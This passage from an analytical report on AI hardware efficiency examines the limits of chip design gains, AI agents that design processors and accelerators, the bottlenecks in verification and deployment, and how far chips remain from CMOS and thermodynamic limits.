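Fuchs and Wentzlaff also argue that design gains run out. In a post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, they write that there are a limited number of ways to map a calculation onto a fixed number of transistors, and that engineers can't find the same improvement twice. Better transistors allow further gains for a while by making new designs possible. In their GPU data, the first architecture on a new manufacturing process usually had a lower return from design than the last architecture on the old process, and later architectures on the new process did better.

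### Number formats and instructions are nearly used up

Narrower number formats, the largest source of gains in Dally's breakdown, have the clearest limit. NVIDIA went from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the width usually doubles the speed, so the two remaining halvings would give a factor of 4, and only if models still worked well with such imprecise numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from narrower numbers can continue.

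Engineers might still get more out of existing short formats. NVIDIA's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, more than the usual factor of 2. But the extra speed comes from giving 4-bit arithmetic more of the chip, which is a one-time gain.

Complex instructions offer even less room for further gains. Dally calculates that fetching and decoding an instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules on an old 45-nanometre process. A 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 2,000 percent. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices spreads the same 30 picojoules over many operations, which reduces the overhead to 22 percent. The total energy per operation therefore falls from 21 times the energy of the arithmetic to 1.22 times, a 17-fold saving. Removing the remaining overhead would save at most another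 factor of 1.22.

Because of these limits, some of the savings behind past rates of progress can't be repeated. In Dally's account, formats and instructions supplied 71 percent of the doublings, so AI-assisted design has to find other savings to continue the trend.

### Data movement and closer fit

Data movement is the most promising place to look for further gains. In a keynote on accelerators, Dally says that low-precision arithmetic takes almost no resources, memory takes many, and communication is "prohibitively expensive". In the 2024 talk, he expects better data movement, sparsity and number formats to make hardware about another 10 times more efficient. He expects more efficient models to add a further factor of 10 to 100, but that gain counts as software.

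Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth for years. On NVIDIA's top GPUs, peak 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth rose by 30 percent a year. Ironwood has 50 times TPU v2's arithmetic speed but only about 10 times its bandwidth. An architecture that reuses each number more times before fetching the next can therefore save time and energy that faster transistors can't.

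*Defying Moore* shows how far memory can limit the gains from better transistors. In its example for language models, a chip spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on moving data from memory and 10 percent on other delays. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, cutting it to 4 percent of the original time. The other delays also shrink to about 4 percent, but moving data still takes 26 percent. The whole job therefore takes 34 percent of the original time, which is only 2.9 times as fast.

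Memory does improve, and its recent progress may be faster than measures of arithmetic suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Part of this progress comes from memory makers, so it isn't all due to design.

Designers can also drop what AI doesn't need. NVIDIA's GPUs used to serve scientific computing as well, which requires 64-bit numbers. Their 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. AMD's top GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA can use the chip area it saves for arithmetic in short number formats.

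Small test chips suggest that much larger energy savings are possible. Dally describes an NVIDIA test chip for language models that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, and in another talk he puts the H100 at 9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The tenfold gap overstates what a product could gain, because the test chip uses shorter numbers, half of its inputs are zeros, and it covers only 0.15 square millimetres. It is also most efficient at 0.46 volts, where it presumably runs at its lowest clock speed, about a twelfth of its highest. A data centre would need far more silicon to do the same work in the same time with such slow circuits.

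### The case for large untapped gains

*Defying Moore* makes the strongest argument that better design could still make chips much more efficient. It describes Galileo, an AI chip design for an old 12-nanometre process. Galileo replaces the GPU's large register files and elaborate scheduling with simple cores, and sends data directly to the cores that need it instead of waiting for them to request it. In simulation, a Galileo chip sized to match NVIDIA's 7-nanometre A100 was 2.5 times as fast at inference and 7 times as power-efficient. A larger simulated version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100 and 3.8 times as power-efficient.

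Those results are remarkable for a chip on an older process, but the efficiency figures look too favourable. The article lists power ratings of 200 watts for the smaller Galileo and 250 for the A100. Based on those ratings, the smaller Galileo does 2.5 × 250/200, or 3.1, times as much work per watt as the A100, not 7 times. The larger Galileo and the H100 have the same power rating, so the larger Galileo does 1.4 times as much work per watt, not 3.8 times.

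Galileo would do even better on a modern process. If all of its power fell in line with the article's scaling estimates, its advantage over a GPU on the same process would be 3- to 11-fold, depending on the GPU and the efficiency figures used. At the TPU's rate of improvement of 1.40-fold a year, a gain that large would take three to seven years of progress from all sources combined.

The lower end is more believable. Nobody has manufactured Galileo, the tests used older models such as BERT, and some of Galileo's advantage comes from comparing a specialised chip with GPUs built for many other tasks as well. Jalapeño, a real specialised chip, leads Blackwell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, partly because it uses newer memory and a newer process. Still, even a factor of 3 would be far more than AI has so far gained by trimming circuits, and most of it would come from architecture.

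A chip that does only one job can gain far more efficiency. Dally cites an accelerator for comparing gene sequences that is 26,000 times as efficient as an ordinary processor. AI chips have already made much of this kind of gain, because they no longer spend most of their energy on instructions. The remaining gain would come from fitting chips more closely to particular models, which is risky because the models in use can change. In 2016 the simplest kind of neural network made up 61 percent of Google's AI workload, and by 2026 Transformers made up 74 percent. Google's TPUs remained useful because their matrix units were general enough to run both. A chip built around one model's exact structure might not have, since an accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

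## What a shorter design cycle is worth once chips must be made and installed

AI agents have begun to shorten chip design, and in 2026 several of them produced small processors within hours or days. This speed is valuable even if an agent's chip is no better than one engineers would have designed, because the chip can arrive earlier. Its value depends on how fast chips are improving anyway, how long manufacturing and installation take, and how much of the world's AI hardware uses the new design.

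### Design Conductor's processor and accelerator

The startup Verkor's agent system, Design Conductor, gives frontier language models access to the tools that chip engineers use. Verkor's paper *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes in detail how the system designed a simple processor, VerCore, in 12 hours.

Design Conductor started with a 219-word document that specified a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, runs at 1.6 gigahertz (billion clock ticks per second) and averages at most 1.5 ticks per instruction. It also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor. It wrote and reviewed a proposal, then wrote the RTL and tests for each module. Next it ran whole programs on the simulated circuit and compared the results with Spike's, step by step. In one run, the third value the circuit stored was wrong. Design Conductor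 traced the error to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and fixed it.

Once the tests passed, Design Conductor laid out the circuit, read the timing reports and changed the RTL where signals arrived late. It finished layouts for several variants before choosing between them. The best one ran at 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the target, and scored about as well on a standard benchmark as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

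Nobody has fabricated VerCore, and no factory could produce its current layout, which uses ASAP7, a model of a 7-nanometre process made for research and teaching. The processor is also tiny. Without its caches it covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 290,000 copies would fit in the area of NVIDIA's H100. Others can already do similar work cheaply. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu reports that an agent produced a comparable processor using one workstation and a consumer AI subscription.

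The models made some mistakes that an experienced designer wouldn't. They sometimes treated Verilog as if it ran line by line, like software, although all the parts of a circuit work at once. They also needed an exact specification. Without the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide it.

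Two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a second version of the system, using newer models, had designed an accelerator called VerTQ in about 80 hours. VerTQ handles attention, the step in which a language model weighs the earlier tokens of a text. Its circuits implement Google's TurboQuant algorithm, which shrinks the stored data about those tokens by a factor of 4.3. Given about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version, Design Conductor worked out the specification itself.

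Design Conductor checked each module against a reference program and the whole design against data from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. These checks exposed a bug, a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs. But Verkor had few simulation servers, so the test through all 36 layers of the model used a context of only 64 tokens. A context of 32,000 tokens would have needed an emulator or a server farm. Design Conductor's instructions also excluded all error handling, which made the task easier than a commercial one.

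VerTQ has not been manufactured as a dedicated chip either. Design Conductor laid it out to run at 125 megahertz on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The published size of 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process is an estimate.

Krishna and colleagues say their second version handles tasks 80 times larger than the first. They ran the first in December 2025 and built the second around models released in April 2026, so the size of the designs agents can manage today is a poor guide to the size they will manage in a year.

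### Redwood and Ricursive Intelligence

Architect Labs, the startup behind Frostbite, announced a larger design called Redwood in August 2026. It is an AI accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification, and Architect Labs reports that its AI system generated the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software from it in under two weeks. A small version, Redwood Nano, runs language models on an AMD FPGA at 250 megahertz, and Architect Labs says the design had no bugs when it first moved from simulation to the FPGA. Running complete models on hardware is a harder test than VerTQ's short simulation.

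Redwood's efficiency figures are projections, however. Architect Labs measured the FPGA version and estimated how the design would perform on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. It projects 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano for a little over half the power, or 3.4 times as much work per watt. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection". An FPGA builds circuits out of programmable parts, which are slower and use more energy than fixed ones, so the projected figures depend heavily on the model used to convert the FPGA measurements.

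NVIDIA plans to release a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano in the first half of 2027 (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). NVIDIA says the successor will use 40 percent less power for the same performance. If that saving applies to the module that Architect Labs measured, Redwood's lead will fall from 3.4 to about 2.0, probably before a manufactured Redwood could reach customers.

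Architect Labs can also change the specification and have new, reverified hardware on the FPGA within 48 hours, not counting full-chip tests, which take as long as the commercial tools need. This turnaround may be more useful than the two-week figure, because designers rarely get a specification right the first time. *Redwood* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next Redwood. The paper calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement, but the model could have given the same help running on an ordinary GPU.

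Ricursive Intelligence, the company founded by AlphaChip's Goldie and Mirhoseini, has similar aims. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, written by one of its investors, describes a future in which chip design takes days instead of two to three years. Ricursive's published results so far concern a language model. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general-purpose relative of the model that powers its chip design platform. It reports that a better training recipe matched an open one on code with up to 16 times less compute, but it reports no chip and no improvement to a circuit. The saving came from software, on NVIDIA's existing chips.

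### Why verification takes so much of the work

Krishna and colleagues compare these projects with the industry norm for a leading chip, which takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip* (2026) gives similar figures for custom chips, about two years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

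The 18 months and the 80 hours cover different amounts of work, so their ratio of about 160 doesn't measure a speedup. The 18 months cover the design of a complete chip, including its memory connections, links to other chips and packaging, to the point where a company will pay to manufacture it. The 80 hours produced VerTQ, a single block that its makers have tested lightly.

One small project did reach tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents and submitted a verified design to a factory after five weeks. The design went on a community shuttle, a production run in which many small designs share the cost. A large AI chip, however, needs its own set of masks, which costs more than $30 million for a 2-nanometre process, according to an estimate Krishna and colleagues cite.

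Verification takes over half of total spending partly because a chip company may have to pay for the masks again to correct a bug, whereas a software company can issue an update.

The other reason is the number of cases to check. Design Conductor also built an adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers and tested it on 918,000 pairs of inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Engineers therefore test random pairs along with the cases most likely to fail, or prove mathematically that the circuit is correct. Agents have the same problem. Although the adder is far simpler than VerCore, Design Conductor spent about nine hours on it and twice as much money as on VerCore, mostly on tests.

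Processors are even harder to check, because an error may appear only after a particular sequence of instructions. In *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Berkeley improved parts of an open-source processor. The modified processor then had to run a benchmark suite of more than 25 trillion instructions without an error. At an assumed 10,000 instructions per second, a software simulator would take 79 years to run the suite, while an FPGA running 50 million per second would take six days.

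Architect Labs reports that its tests reached over 95 percent coverage in every block of Redwood. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of situations on a list that the tests reach. High coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because a test can exercise a faulty line without revealing the fault, and the list may omit the situation that triggers a fault.

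People also have to decide whether to trust the result. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck in their second version. If an 80-hour run needs four weeks of review, the whole process takes about a month, and an agent twice as fast would shorten it by less than two days.

### The value of finishing sooner

If chips become more efficient by a factor of g every year, a chip that arrives t years sooner is better than its contemporaries by

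value of speed = gᵗ

Krishna and colleagues expect teams with agents to tape out the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months. Cutting the time from 18 months to 3 would save 1.25 years. At the TPUs' 1.53-fold yearly gain, 1.25 years of progress would be 1.53^1.25, or 1.7-fold.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that everything contributing to the 1.53 arrives 15 months sooner. Finishing the RTL early doesn't bring forward TSMC's next process or the next generation of memory, so only design's share of the progress can arrive early. In the TPU record, everything apart from the manufacturing process and the number format improved efficiency 4.9-fold in eight years, or 1.22-fold a year, though that includes some gains from memory and packaging. The table compares four assumptions about what arrives early.

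| Progress that arrives early | g per year | 15 months saved | 30 months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.90 |
| All of it, measured at 16 bits | 1.40 | 1.52 | 2.32 |
| All except process and number format | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| A third of the doublings | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.43 |

The last column is for a project shortened from 36 months to 6. The third row seems the most reasonable for a chip designer, and it puts the value of saving 15 months at about 1.3. If a bug in the faster design requires an extra round of masks that takes four months, the saving falls to 11 months and its value to 1.20.

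These multipliers are still larger than most of those from shorter wires or smaller circuits. Speed is also worth a lot of money. Sequoia Capital cites 2024 reports that a delay of several months to NVIDIA's Blackwell could cost more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025 alone.

A company can also use the time saved to start designing later instead of finishing earlier. *Redwood* argues that architects now fix a design years before the chip is available in volume, while the AI models it has to run change within months. They hedge with a more general chip, which is less efficient, and it loses more efficiency if the new models suit it badly. Architects who start 15 months later know more about the models and can specialise the chip more closely for them. Design can be quick, as Verkor showed by publishing VerTQ, its design for TurboQuant, 44 days after Google announced that algorithm. A manufactured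 version would take much longer, and by then AI companies might prefer another algorithm.

### Why the gain happens once

Suppose a company plans new chips for January 2029, 2031 and 2033. If agents take 15 months off every design, the chips arrive in October 2027, 2029 and 2031. This gives the company about 1.3 times the computing power it would have had on the old schedule, but that factor doesn't grow, because the chips are still two years apart. Once a design takes 3 months, cutting that to zero would multiply computing power by only another 1.05.

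The company could bring out a chip every year instead of every two. Its data centres would then contain newer chips on average. But the efficiency of its best chip would rise faster only if the company also came up with ideas faster. Otherwise each new chip would improve on the last by half as much.

Agents can let engineers try more ideas. Krishna and colleagues expect that a team of 100 people that now works on one design will explore many at once, each in enough detail to produce a layout. Cui and colleagues say agents can implement tens or even hundreds of designs in parallel.

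More attempts help, but with diminishing returns if they are all variations on the same design. If the efficiency of the variants follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and engineers can always identify the best one, the best of 10 variants is on average 7.7 percent better than a typical one. The best of 100 is 12.5 percent better, and the best of 1,000 is 16.2 percent better.

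Unlike the gain from the 15 months, this one can recur. If engineers try 100 variants for every two-year generation and start each generation from the best variant of the last, efficiency rises by an extra 12.5 percent per generation. That is about 6 percent a year, enough to raise the yearly growth factor from 1.53 to 1.62. This only works if each generation's best variant leaves as much room for improvement as the one before.

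Finding the best variant is also slow, because the most realistic tests take the longest. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improved a simple processor while a person set the goals and approved the work. The project logged 115 RTL simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and four runs on a physical board.

### From tape-out to a working data centre

OpenAI's Jalapeño took nine months to design before tape-out, but deployment is due to start about 13 months after tape-out, and most production may come only after about two years.

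The time needed to make and install chips limits the value of faster design. If design takes 18 months and another 18 pass between tape-out and large-scale use, agents that cut design to 3 months would shorten the total from 36 months to 21. Design would be six times as fast, but the whole process would take only 42 percent less time. If each generation of chips had to be in use before it could help design the next, a decade would fit 5.7 generations instead of 3.3. Even instant design would raise that to only 6.7.

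Once a chip is designed, a factory needs months to make the first chips, and months more if the engineers order a revised version. A better design tool doesn't shorten either wait. The chip then needs a share of the factory's production lines, which other customers also want.

Packaging follows. The compute silicon in a large AI chip sits next to several stacks of memory on a common base, so a shortage of any one part can hold up the finished product:

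finished chips = the smallest of (compute dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

Suppose a company has a million compute dies, one for each chip, and enough packaging capacity for all of them, but only 6 million memory stacks. If each chip needs eight stacks, the company can finish 750,000 chips. Designing the chip 15 months sooner wouldn't increase that number, but a design that does the same work with seven stacks would add 107,000 chips, or 14 percent. AI may therefore be more useful when it reduces the need for a scarce part than when it saves time. Memory is scarce at present, which is one reason Verkor chose an algorithm that uses less of it.

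Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Buyers would therefore quickly buy a better chip. But when wafers and memory are scarce, each new chip takes the place of another, so its multiplier should be measured against the chip that would otherwise have used those wafers and that memory.

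The finished chips need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, another 2 million H100-equivalents would need 1.3 gigawatts, though newer chips should need less. If a more efficient design lets the chips do 6 percent more work per joule, they need about 75 megawatts less for the same work, and the operator can use that power to run more chips.

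Operators then have to install, connect and test the chips. When Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power, it allows for a lag of several months between NVIDIA's sale of chips and the date when OpenAI can use them (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

### From new chips to the whole fleet

A new design improves only the chips that use it. Count the fleet's capacity without the improvement as 1, and let s be the share of this capacity that gains a multiplier m. The rest, 1 − s, stays the same, so the total is (1 − s) + s × m, or

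fleet multiplier = 1 + s(m − 1)

If a tenth of the capacity gains a multiplier of 1.3, the whole fleet gains 1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.03.

Epoch AI's recent estimates show how large s can be. In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. These figures are approximate because they rest on company reports, analysts' estimates and news stories.

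If a fleet's capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old, ignoring retired chips. The other 38 percent (1/2.6) was there a year ago. At this pace, an improvement in all new chips would spread through the fleet very quickly. The table shows the fleet multiplier for three gains: an AI-designed chip that is 6 percent better, 15 months of design progress, and the upper limit of 1.7.

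| Time since all new chips gained m | Share s | m = 1.06 | m = 1.28 | m = 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 1 year | 62% | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 2 years | 85% | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.60 |

After two years, the old chips provide little of the total computing power. New chips may spread even faster through the capacity used to run AI agents, which grows 4.6-fold a year. By the same calculation, 78 percent of that capacity is less than a year old.

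The table assumes that every chip company gets the improvement at once, which is unlikely. A more realistic case is that only Google's chips improve. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If the world's fleet continued to grow 2.6-fold a year from 15 million H100-equivalents in January, it reached about 30 million by the end of that quarter, and the new TPUs made up about 7 percent of it. A 6 percent gain in all of these TPUs would multiply the world's computing power by 1.004. The 0.9 percent gain estimated earlier for Trillium's shorter wires would multiply it by 1.0006.

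The computing power of the same shipments doubled in one quarter while the number of chips rose by 65 percent, so the average chip became about 21 percent more powerful. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of the growth came from shipping more chips and 28 percent from shipping better ones. Chip sales in general follow a similar pattern. If new chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and their total computing power rises 2.5-fold, each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electrical power as the previous year's.

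New chip generations can take a while to appear in these figures. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026, so Epoch AI's estimate includes none of that chip's gains. Epoch AI suggests that a lull between generations may explain some signs of slower growth.

Epoch AI counts capacity when companies sell the chips, and much of it isn't running yet. If installation takes four months (an assumption) and total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, working capacity equals the total from four months ago, which is 2.6^(−1/3), or 73 percent, of today's total. Installing all chips one month sooner would raise working capacity by a factor of 2.6^(1/12), or 1.08. Like the 15 months in design, this is a one-off gain, but it would apply to every company's chips at once. It is also twice what the fleet would gain in a year if every new chip were 6 percent more efficient.

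## How far chips are from their physical limits

Chips can't keep improving forever, because every operation needs some energy. Their limit depends on whether the industry keeps using CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 240 times as many as the best chips of 2026. The Landauer limit, which applies to any machine that erases information, is more than ten thousand times higher than the CMOS limit.

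### The ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues add up the energy that switches the transistors and the energy that charges the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the supply voltage. N appears twice because each transistor that switches must charge at least one wire. The formula leaves out leakage. Eighty billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts at the rate measured for that type, while the same number of a newer type would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

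To estimate N, Ho and colleagues start with a bare 4-bit multiplier, which takes about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch on each tick, N is 30. Real chips also need circuits that control the arithmetic and supply it with data. NVIDIA's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per tick. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The range for N therefore runs from 30 to 3,000.

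| Quantity | Range at the limit | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | 0.63 |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

The middle of each range here is the geometric mean, the square root of the bottom value times the top value. With the middle values, switching takes 52 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per operation and charging the wires takes 55, which allows 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published estimate is half as high because Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges. In a typical draw, one of the two energies is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

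The wire figures are the most optimistic part of the model. An industry roadmap projects no improvement in wire capacitance over the next 15 years. It also projects a supply of 0.6 volts and transistor spacing that shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the 190-nanometre wires at the top of the range. With those three values and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone would use about 4.1 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation, and the ceiling would fall to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is only 12 times what the best current chips do. A 240-fold gain would require far better wires and far lower voltages than the roadmap projects.

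The lowest possible voltage is also hard to reach. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Some studies find that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, and another argues that practical chips need 0.5 volts.

Ho and colleagues express the overall uncertainty in their estimate as a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. They summarize the room for improvement over the H100 as 50- to 1,000-fold. Their ceiling applies only to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. It does not cover optical links, carbon nanotube wires or circuits that compute inside memory.

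### The room left in 2026

The familiar figure of about 200-fold is the ratio of the ceiling to the efficiency of the H100, which does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues assume a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Their ceiling at 16 bits is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

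The table uses NVIDIA's Rubin to update the comparison in three number formats. NVIDIA lists Rubin's peak speeds as 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 35 quadrillion at 4 bits. The table uses the lower of Rubin's two power ratings, 1,800 watts.

| Number format | CMOS ceiling (operations per joule) | Rubin | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 130-fold |
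| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 120-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240-fold |

Jalapeño also does 1.9 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, so it has the same room for improvement. Microsoft's inference chip is further from the ceiling. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, it does just over 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at 750 watts, which leaves room for about a 350-fold improvement in efficiency. At 2,300 watts, the higher power rating described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Rubin has room for a 310-fold improvement.

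At 16 bits, the remaining room for efficiency gains has shrunk from 207-fold with the H100 to 130-fold with Rubin. Rubin has more room at 4 bits, because going from 16 to 4 bits raises the assumed ceiling 16-fold but Rubin's efficiency only about ninefold. Mixing formats is misleading, since dividing the 4-bit ceiling by the H100's 16-bit efficiency gives 3,400-fold, and dividing the 16-bit ceiling by Rubin's 4-bit efficiency gives only 15-fold.

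NVIDIA also advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, but that figure, which assumes sparsity, counts operations the chip skips because a number is zero. Using it would reduce the apparent room for improvement to 170-fold, although the circuits would be no closer to their physical limit.

Allowing for the factor of five in either direction, the 240-fold room for improvement at 4 bits could be anywhere from about 50-fold to 1,200-fold. The room is larger for a whole data centre, because cooling, networking and other processors also use electricity. NVIDIA says 40,000 Rubin GPUs fit in a 100-megawatt site and together do 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. That is 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, or 1/340 of the CMOS ceiling.

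### The Landauer limit

Beyond CMOS, a more basic limit comes from thermodynamics. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so erasing the bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means they must absorb heat of at least

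kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

for a room temperature of 300 kelvin, or 27°C. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, the figure that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also uses.

Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three pairs of inputs produced it.

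Forethought estimates how many bits a chip must erase to turn two 8-bit numbers into a single 8-bit result. The operation erases at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more, so Forethought assumes 10. It rounds the Landauer limit to 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so the gap is a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Rubin does 9.7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, so Forethought's round number for today's chips still holds.

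The next table repeats the calculation for Rubin with other formats and other numbers of erasures.

| Number format | Bits erased per operation | Limit (operations per joule) | Orders of magnitude above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 |
| 8-bit | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 |
| 4-bit | 5 | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 |
| 4-bit | 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 |
| 4-bit | 300 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.8 |

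The size of the gap depends heavily on how many bits each operation erases, but hardly at all on the number format if erasures grow in proportion to the number of digits. About ten erasures per operation is close to the logical minimum, but real circuits erase intermediate results at every gate. If an operation uses 300 switches, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, and each switch erases a bit, the gap shrinks to 4.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 60,000. Forethought's factor of a million or more therefore assumes circuits that erase almost no intermediate results.

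*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a much larger gap, putting AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times below the thermodynamic limit. It measures energy per token, and a token takes around 10¹² operations. Using fewer operations per token is a gain in software efficiency, so that part of the gap doesn't measure how much chips can improve.

### Why real chips stop earlier

Heat makes electrons move randomly, which can flip a bit. As a rough rule, the chance of an error is e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between 0 and 1. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the chance is one half, so the bit is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch on each cycle, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. Keeping errors below one per second then requires a barrier of at least 44 kT, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.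 That is 64 times the Landauer limit and almost exactly in the middle of Ho and colleagues' range for Q.

Combining this with the other parts of their model gives a path from the Landauer limit down to today's chips.

| What the calculation includes | 4-bit operations per joule | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 5 erasures per operation | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| 300 switches instead of 5 erasures | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 60 |
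| Enough energy per switch to be reliable | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 60 |
| Wires, in the full CMOS estimate | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| Rubin | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240 |

Most of the 6.6 orders of magnitude therefore lie above the CMOS ceiling, which conventional chips can't exceed. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the human brain may be up to 100 times as efficient as AI chips at their peak but is still about a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, though operations in a brain are hard to count.

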